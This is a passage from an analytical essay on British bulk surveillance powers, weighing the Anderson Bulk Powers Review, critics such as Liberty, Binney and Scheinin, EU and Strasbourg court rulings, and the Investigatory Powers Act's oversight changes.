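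His argument also assumes that the agencies knew how well bulk interception worked. David Anderson found two years later that they made little attempt to measure its success or failure precisely. He had the impression that they thought its usefulness too obvious to need measuring.

### The Bulk Powers Review

The government commissioned Anderson's review in May 2016 under pressure from the opposition, while the Bill was going through Parliament, and gave him three months to complete it. His team consisted of a former GCHQ director of technology, a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, and a barrister who had spent years challenging secret evidence on behalf of terrorism suspects. All three already had high-level security clearance.

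Anderson's team examined about 60 case studies and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. For many of the cases, they read the original intelligence reports and asked the analysts involved whether another method would have worked. Anderson asked whether a bulk power had made a significant contribution, not whether it had stopped a plot by itself, since investigations nearly always combine several sources. He also demanded internal papers, including any that hurt the agencies' case, and received a large number unredacted.

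| Power | Anderson's finding | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Proven case | Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports |
| Bulk acquisition of communications data | Proven case | About 5% of GCHQ's reports; 20,042 MI5 applications to examine the data in 2015 |
| Bulk personal datasets | Proven case | Daily, particularly at MI5 and MI6 |
| Bulk equipment interference | Distinct case, not yet proven | Never used |

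Some of the cases answered Lewis's question. In one, GCHQ searched for patterns of behaviour that suggested attack planning and found an email address in contact with someone in Britain. The emails revealed more members of the network and details of the plot, and the police arrested the British contact and several associates. Anderson was satisfied that GCHQ would not otherwise have discovered them. In another, data from bulk interception helped GCHQ sort through about 1,600 leads within days of terrorist attacks in France. Requests to foreign companies might have taken months.

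Liberty had argued that none of the government's published examples showed that bulk powers were strictly necessary. It proposed that GCHQ should filter the cable more narrowly and store only the communications of suspects and their contacts. Software could add new contacts almost immediately, under rules a judge had approved in advance. Liberty thought this would have worked when GCHQ found an unknown man in touch with an extremist in Syria, because GCHQ could have started with the extremist and traced his contacts.

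Anderson had seen the file and concluded that following known contacts would not have led to the man's email address. The extremists were using several means of communication to hide their activities, a detail missing from the published account. His answer is a good one for that case, but it also shows that Liberty was poorly placed to win the argument, since it had to propose alternatives without knowing the facts that might rule them out.

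Liberty suggested catching people who buy images of child abuse by using the website itself as the selector and collecting only the traffic to it. Anderson answered this suggestion less fully. His discussion of alternatives in this field concentrated on asking companies for data, which he thought slower and less complete.

Both sides also drew on the National Academy of Sciences. Liberty quoted its remark that fast, effective targeted collection might make bulk information about past events unnecessary. Anderson quoted its conclusion that no other source could completely replace bulk collection. The two statements are compatible. The disagreement is about whether targeted collection can yet be made fast and effective enough.

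The review is the strongest public evidence that bulk interception works, and much stronger than anything Omand offered in 2014. Its main weakness is that the agencies supplied the case studies, although the internal papers were a partial check on which ones they chose. Anderson acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of the agencies' work, and he could not calculate how often searches failed because nobody had kept count.

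### Were analysts drowning in data?

William Binney, a technical director at the NSA until 2001, thought that bulk collection was making people less safe. He told the parliamentary committee on the draft Bill that bulk collection overwhelmed analysts with material, made them lose focus and had cost lives. He favoured selecting useful data close to the point of collection.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer on that committee, took up the argument in The Register's *No, HMG, bulk data surveillance is NOT inevitable*. He wrote that enlarging the haystack means "sometimes you won't find that needle". The security services had already known of most of the people behind the major attacks on the West in the previous decade, so he wanted more resources to follow up existing leads.

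His point about known attackers is serious, but it is based only on attacks that succeeded. It leaves out the plots that the agencies stopped, where one would expect to find the benefits of bulk data. The French case also suggests that bulk data can help overstretched investigators decide which leads to follow first.

David Wells, who worked at GCHQ from 2005 to 2013, compared bulk data to Google, where a larger index usually improves the answer to a well-framed question. Anderson's team looked into Binney's criticism and found that GCHQ's filters threw out unwanted data at several stages, with no sign that the volume was counter-productive. But Anderson agreed with Binney that analysts work better when the system reduces the material quickly. Binney's experience was 15 years old by then, and his description of smart collection sounds similar to what GCHQ said it was already doing.

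The American evidence was mixed. A US oversight board found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of domestic telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation, a finding Liberty relied on heavily. But the same board thought highly of a second programme, which picked foreign targets' messages out of internet traffic, and Anderson considered this much closer to British bulk interception. He was also right that the telephone programme was a poor guide to Britain's bulk acquisition power, since the NSA had searched its records for only about 300 starting numbers in 2012. However, Britain's heavier use of its power does not in itself prove greater value, and Anderson's conclusion about that power depends on the case studies.

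### The unproven case for bulk hacking

The evidence for bulk equipment interference was thinner because GCHQ had never used the proposed power. It had hacked devices on a large scale, including to identify extremists in Syria, but under targeted warrants. All the government's published examples were hypothetical, and Liberty objected that these were not operational cases.

Anderson accepted that such examples were artificial, but he still thought encryption would increasingly force GCHQ to collect information from devices, sometimes before it knew which ones mattered. He urged "very considerable caution", because hacking can reach files their owner never sent to anyone and can damage equipment by accident. GCHQ had recorded operations that made targeted computers fail.

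He expected GCHQ to use the power sparingly. In December 2018 the security minister, Ben Wallace, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that GCHQ would need it for a higher proportion of its overseas hacking than the government had expected. That suggests there was operational demand for the power, but Parliament had approved it on the basis of a forecast that proved too low.

### Can anyone judge whether a bulk warrant is proportionate?

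Anderson's terms of reference excluded proportionality, which ministers said was for Parliament to decide. He avoided calling the powers "necessary" because readers might think the word implied proportionality. A power can be useful and still be excessive, and he warned that passing every successful power into law would lead to a police state. His report therefore supports Omand on whether bulk powers work, but not on whether the results justify the intrusion.

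Martin Scheinin, a professor of international law at the European University Institute, doubted that anyone could make that judgement. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Oral evidence* (2016) session in April, he said that the Bill set the wrong test. It required ministers to compare the surveillance with its aim, such as national security, but almost anything looks proportionate when compared with the whole of national security. He said they should instead compare the harm to people's rights with the security benefit that the surveillance would actually produce.

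Scheinin's objection went beyond the wording. He argued that a bulk warrant covers so many people, in such different situations, that a minister has too little information to assess the effect on their rights. Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, asked whether this meant there should be no bulk powers at all. "The short answer is: correct," Scheinin replied. He would have replaced a dozen or so broad warrants with perhaps 2,000 narrower ones, each for a particular scenario and method.

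The government's own description of bulk hacking gives Scheinin some support. The government reserved the power for cases in which the minister and judge could not assess necessity and proportionality "to a sufficient degree at the time of issuing the warrant". Later controls on what analysts may examine can limit the harm, but Scheinin thought they could not justify a warrant that nobody had been able to assess properly.

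Michael Drury, GCHQ's former director of legal affairs, told the same session that he did not recognise this description. He said senior judges on the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had examined bulk interception thoroughly and found it consistent with human rights law. GCHQ also told Anderson that separate warrants for all its overseas targets could be prohibitively cumbersome. That practical objection to Scheinin's alternative is probably sound for some operations, but it does not show how a minister can weigh an intrusion of unknown extent.

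### What the EU court decided

Omand told the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill in December 2015 that the Bill contained "the basis of the gold standard for Europe". At the same hearing, he and Bernal disagreed over whether EU case law condemned bulk collection even when followed by selection. That month the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Written Evidence to the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill* (2015) called many of the proposed powers "plainly incompatible" with European human rights law or EU law.

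Parliament's human rights committee took a more favourable view in June 2016, when it reported that existing European human rights judgments did not make bulk powers inherently unlawful. Privacy International compared that reading to a sand castle in *Sandcastles At Low Tide*. Iain Cameron, a law professor at Uppsala, had already told the committee that the Strasbourg human rights court accepted bulk interception under tight conditions but that the EU's Court of Justice might not.

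The EU court first ruled on this question on 21 December 2016, a few weeks after the Investigatory Powers Act became law. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, had begun the case against an earlier British statute. The court held that governments could not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, but could order targeted retention to combat serious crime, with strict limits on access. The ruling did not concern GCHQ's cable taps, and it left the position on national security uncertain.

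In October 2020 the court ruled on bulk acquisition in a case brought by Privacy International. Britain argued that national security lay outside EU law. The court held that EU law still applied when a state imposed duties on telecoms companies, and that a state could not require them to hand everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. In French and Belgian cases decided the same day, it allowed governments facing a serious threat to national security to make companies retain everyone's data for a limited period, subject to independent review.

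Bernal was therefore largely right about bulk acquisition. MI5 officers had to apply before they could examine the data, so the system did separate collection from selection, as in Omand's distinction, but the EU court still found the original transfer unlawful. The court also said that where a state intercepts communications directly, without placing duties on companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply instead. That left GCHQ's own cable taps to the Strasbourg court. Anderson had found in 2016 that bulk acquisition was "crucial" and that targeted requests could not match it, but four years later the EU court held that it went beyond what was strictly necessary in a democratic society.

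## Authorisation, oversight and public trust under the Investigatory Powers Act

Omand's case for bulk interception depends on the law that controls it, and his opinion of that law changed between 2014 and 2015. In February 2014 he advised the Intelligence and Security Committee to leave RIPA alone and update its codes of practice. He thought it "bogus" to argue that an Act older than Facebook must be inadequate. He also warned reformers that a modernised definition of communications data might let the agencies see more without a warrant. That October he told the committee that the Act worked well, though he would support amending it if somebody made the case. By July 2015 he had put his name to a report calling for a new law.

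### The Independent Surveillance Review

Nick Clegg, then Deputy Prime Minister, commissioned *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015) from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. The panel included former heads of all three intelligence agencies, a retired police officer, an investigative journalist, parliamentarians, a law professor and an internet entrepreneur, and its conclusions were unanimous. Professional Security reported that the panel had seen no evidence that the government knowingly broke the law when it intercepted communications, or that it used bulk collection as a "perpetual window" into private lives. But the panel found that the legal framework was unclear and had not kept up with technology.

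The RUSI panel wanted both a minister and a judge to approve national security warrants, and wanted police warrants to go straight to a judge. It proposed replacing three oversight bodies with a single National Intelligence and Surveillance Office. It also wanted people to be able to appeal against decisions of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (IPT), the court that hears complaints about surveillance. Judges who found a material error or arguable illegality while inspecting the agencies would be able to refer the case to the tribunal themselves.

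Omand summed up the report the next month, in an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas website, as "rule of law, regulation and restraint". Rule of law meant open and clear legislation, regulation meant strict authorisation and independent oversight, and restraint meant that intruding into citizens' private lives should never become routine for the state. Restraint in this sense fits bulk interception awkwardly, because GCHQ taps cables continuously and Omand accepted a year later that the tapping itself engages privacy rights. It makes more sense as a limit on what analysts look at.

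The panel's unanimous conclusions did not include a finding that bulk collection worked. Heather Brooke, the journalist on the panel, wrote in *The Independent Surveillance Review Panel* (2015) that its members could not judge whether it did, because only people with a stake in promoting the techniques could see the data. She compared this to letting a drug company keep its clinical trials secret. The Bulk Powers Review addressed part of her objection a year later.

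### Lawful practices that the public could not know about

In December 2015 Omand told the Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill that the Bill was the culmination of 500 years of history. He said the Crown had used its prerogative in secret for centuries. Parliament then voted money for secret work and asked no questions. In recent decades it had passed a patchwork of laws that left the work "lawful but not understood". The Bill would put that work under laws that a citizen could understand.

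Lord Strasburger asked Omand why governments had spent 15 years introducing intrusive powers without Parliament's explicit approval. Omand did not defend the practice, but said that ministers of all parties had worked on a principle of "legal compliance", authorising anything that existing statutes allowed. In his account, the IPT changed this by finding that GCHQ's activity might be lawful under individual statutes but fail the test of the rule of law, because it was not clear to the public. "Or to Parliament," said Strasburger, and Omand agreed.

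The tribunal had reached that finding in a case that Liberty, Privacy International and others brought after Snowden's disclosures. In December 2014 it upheld the system of bulk warrants. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangements for receiving material from the NSA had breached human rights law until the government disclosed some of the rules during the case. The fault lay in the secrecy of the rules, and publishing a summary was enough to correct it, although The Next Web's *UK government faces new calls for judicial sign-off on snooping warrants* (2015) described the decision as a ruling that GCHQ had unlawfully accessed millions of communications. A few months before the February ruling, the MP Fiona Mactaggart had complained to Omand that the tribunal rarely found against the government.

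In October 2016 the tribunal applied similar reasoning to bulk acquisition and bulk personal datasets. The agencies had used both for years before ministers admitted it in 2015, and the tribunal held that this use had breached the right to privacy until then. The ruling supports Strasburger more than Omand. Omand's remedy of updating the codes would not have helped, because officials could not have written an honest code for powers that ministers would not admit the agencies were using.

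### What the 2016 Act did for bulk warrants

Under RIPA, a minister alone issued bulk warrants. The 2016 Act introduced the double lock, which David Anderson credited to the RUSI panel in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). The minister must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The warrant must list every operational purpose for which analysts may select material.

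GCHQ can still copy the Leeds student's email as it crosses the Atlantic. But if analysts know she is in Britain and want to find and read her messages in the intercepted traffic, they need a separate warrant, also subject to the double lock. RIPA had required only the minister's permission.

The Act also replaced the old oversight bodies with one Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who has a staff of inspectors, and created a right of appeal from the tribunal. Both changes followed the panel's recommendations closely. Omand lost the argument about police interception warrants, which the Home Secretary continued to sign. He told the committee that he was disappointed but that this did no harm, as "it is just additional work".

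He gave a constitutional reason for treating the two kinds of warrant differently. The agencies belong to the state, so a minister should sign their warrants and answer to Parliament if something terrible happens. The police are operationally independent of the government, so a judge alone could decide on their requests. The distinction is sensible, though a minister cannot fully explain a secret warrant in Parliament.

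Two former ministers spoke after Omand at the same hearing and gave some idea of how closely ministers examined warrants before signing them. Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, recalled receiving about 2,500 warrants a year and refusing 2% or 3%. Some came in the middle of the night, when he was "not as compos mentis" as he might have been. Owen Paterson, a former Northern Ireland Secretary, worried that involving judges would slow down urgent decisions. Blunkett's account is a good argument for having a second person review warrants, because even a conscientious minister is a weak safeguard when tired and working alone.

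### Could the judges do more than check the process?

Valerie Vaz, a Labour MP and former government lawyer, doubted that the judge's part in the "double lock" would be an effective safeguard. At the Science and Technology Committee, she said that judicial review, the standard the Bill set for the commissioners, looks only at whether a minister followed the right process. "That is quite wrong," Omand replied, saying that judicial review involving human rights is not just about process.

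Omand was right about the law, because a judge in a case concerning a human right has to consider whether the interference is proportionate, which means looking at the substance of the decision. In 2018 the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner published guidance confirming that his judges would not simply ask whether a reasonable minister could have signed the warrant. But Omand did not address another basis for Vaz's worry, which is that the judge hears only from the government's side and so depends on the agency to describe its own operation accurately.

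To make the system more trustworthy, Omand also suggested publishing anonymised specimen warrants, so that people could see the facts and legal analysis put before a minister. He thought parliamentary overseers should "eyeball" the heads of the agencies and test their "moral calibre", because self-regulation was the most important kind, "as anyone who has brought up a teenager knows". Outsiders could check specimen warrants but not a committee's opinion of someone's character, and a database can still be badly run under honest leaders.

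Omand wanted few sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless Parliament renews it. He feared that a law might lapse when Parliament was unwilling to pass another, and he thought the Bill's definitions would last. Paul Bernal wanted sunset clauses in almost everything, because technology and people's habits change quickly.

Omand believed that the authorities should have a right to seek access to encrypted messages, but no guarantee of success. He opposed mandatory back doors, which would weaken internet security for everyone.

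### The contrast with America

Ross Anderson thought Britain had drawn the wrong lesson from Snowden. He told the Joint Committee that all branches of the American government had "rowed back". President Obama had ordered the NSA to minimise the information it held on foreigners of no interest to it. National security letters, which are official demands for records, would no longer stay secret for ever. Congress had let the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records lapse. If Britain instead confirmed its agencies' powers, he said, undecided countries such as Brazil and India might follow it, and foreign customers might stop trusting British security products.

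Omand answered that the Bill's checks meant none of this needed to happen, unless Britain had a malign government and agencies that flouted the law. He gave a better reply in his written evidence of 2014, which said that American law protects Americans more strongly than foreigners, whereas British law distinguishes between people by location, not nationality. The American reforms partly support his point, since the largest protected people in the United States, and the NSA went on collecting foreigners' internet messages. However, Obama's order gave foreigners some protection, and Omand's point is little comfort to people overseas whose messages GCHQ collects.

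Privacy International objected that the Act made untargeted surveillance legal when Parliament should have stopped it. Ross Anderson had complained that the Bill was legalising things GCHQ had been doing without anyone's knowledge. Omand would have described the same change as bringing secret work under the rule of law, and both descriptions are accurate. Parliament had now voted for the powers knowingly, which answers Strasburger's complaint about secrecy but does not establish that the powers are proportionate.

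### What the poll and the official findings can show

In his written evidence, Omand treated the January 2014 poll, in which 71% put reducing the threat first, as a clear sign that the public already had confidence in the system.

In the same evidence, Omand said confidence meant that people should be able to trust that the law is up to date and accessible, that officials share democratic values and are subject to adequate checks, and that they assess threats fairly. A question about priorities does not measure any of these kinds of trust, because someone can put terrorism first and still think the law is a mess, as Omand's own panel did 18 months later.

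In the same poll, about two thirds of respondents backed the agencies in finding criminals and terrorists by monitoring the communications of the public at large. Most people expected that this was already happening, although Omand was telling the committee that it was not. This result is more awkward for him because it shows considerable tolerance of surveillance, including a kind he rejected, but not that people understood or endorsed the filtering system he was defending.

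Omand also relied on official findings, telling the Science and Technology Committee in November 2015 that the Interception Commissioner, the IPT, the Intelligence and Security Committee, David Anderson and Omand's own panel had all concluded that Britain did not conduct mass surveillance. Most of them had seen secret material, so their findings are good evidence that analysts were not reading people's email at will. The findings carry less weight on whether automated collection counts as mass surveillance, because seeing secret material does not settle how to define the term.

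### The Strasbourg judgment of 2021

In October 2014 Omand said that the European Court of Human Rights allowed states to intercept communications if they did so under published law, with independent oversight and regulation. He said that the United Kingdom "complies exactly with those conditions", a claim that a court later tested.

Campaigners and journalists challenged RIPA's bulk warrants at the European Court of Human Rights. They won in part in September 2018 but thought the ruling too weak and appealed to the court's Grand Chamber. Its judgment of 25 May 2021, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, upheld the principle Omand had argued for. The judges called bulk interception "of vital importance" in identifying threats to national security and held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not prohibit it. They also accepted that a government could not realistically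 list every selector in a warrant.

But the judges found that RIPA's bulk warrants had violated the right to privacy. They wanted "end-to-end safeguards", meaning an assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage, with stronger protection as the intrusion grows. They required someone independent of the government, though not necessarily a judge, to approve the operation at the outset. They also criticised ministers' certificates for being too vague. One certificate described the material analysts could examine simply as "material providing intelligence on terrorism", as defined in the Terrorism Act. They doubted that collecting communications data in bulk was necessarily less intrusive than collecting content, a point Bernal had made in 2015.

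The Council of Europe's *United Kingdom* (2024) sets out how Britain dealt with the main failings:

| Safeguard missing under RIPA | What Britain did |
|---|---|
| Approval by someone independent of the government | The double lock in the 2016 Act |
| Categories of selectors named in the warrant application | The 2016 Act's list of operational purposes |
| Internal approval before an analyst targets an identifiable person | A new procedure within the agencies, outside the Act |
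| Independent approval of searches for journalists' confidential material | An order amending the Act in 2024 |

The 2016 Act had supplied the most important safeguard five years before the judgment. The second remedy is less complete. An operational purpose shows a judge why analysts want to search, but a category of selectors would also show how, for instance by using suspects' email addresses or by looking for a pattern of behaviour. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, nevertheless accepted the British measures and closed the case in December 2024. The Grand Chamber had ruled only on RIPA.

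Omand was therefore wrong to say "exactly". In a later settlement with two other applicants, one of them Human Rights Watch, the government acknowledged that the bulk warrant system had breached the right to privacy, according to Privacy International. In fairness to Omand, in 2014 the court had not yet spelt out these requirements for bulk interception, and its first judgment in the case did not require independent approval. He was also on the panel that recommended the double lock.

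Omand's case was stronger on oversight after a warrant had been issued. The court found the Interception Commissioner's supervision independent and effective. In 2016 the Commissioner's office inspected 970 warrants, equivalent to 61% of those in force at the end of the year. It also read the explanations analysts had to record for each new selector, partly from a drop-down menu and partly in their own words. The judges called the IPT a "robust judicial remedy", but decided that these checks could not make up for the ones missing at the start.

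The case also revealed how long GCHQ kept what it intercepted. It discarded traffic at once if it was checking only for a selector and found no match, and kept traffic for a few days if it needed to run more complex searches. It could keep unselected communications data for up to several months. The published code mentioned only a normal maximum of two years, so officials had again kept secret a fact that would have reassured people. The judges said that the government should publish the shorter limits.

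### Problems and changes since the Act

The most serious test of the new system was MI5's handling of data. In January 2023 the IPT ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held material obtained under warrants, because some of its computer systems lacked proper controls on keeping and deleting it. The failings went back to 2014, but MI5 did not report them to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner until 2019. The tribunal also found that the Home Office had not made adequate enquiries before ministers approved further warrants. For part of that time judges were also approving MI5's warrants, unaware of the problem. The double lock had not exposed it, which suggests that inspecting databases matters at least as much as reviewing applications.

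The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened the controls on bulk personal datasets. It created a lighter system for datasets in which people have "low or no reasonable expectation of privacy", such as some published records. Once a judge has approved a category of these datasets, an agency can authorise further ones in that category itself. The agencies had wanted this system partly so that they could train machine-learning systems on large collections of public data without seeking a full warrant for each. The Act also extended warrants for more sensitive datasets from six months to 12.

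The lighter rules are reasonable for an archive of newspaper articles, but they are harder to justify if an agency combines several public datasets to build a picture of someone's life. Omand recognised this danger in 2016 when he proposed treating a complete browsing history like content.

Omand's assurance about encryption also looks less convincing now. In December 2015 he told the Joint Committee that he did not see a back door in the Bill, and Bernal replied that many technology companies disagreed. The Act allows ministers, with a judge's approval, to order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest optional protection for stored data from British customers, after reports that the Home Office had served it with such an order. The government would not confirm that the order existed and asked the IPT to keep even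 the bare details of Apple's legal challenge secret, which the tribunal refused to do in April.
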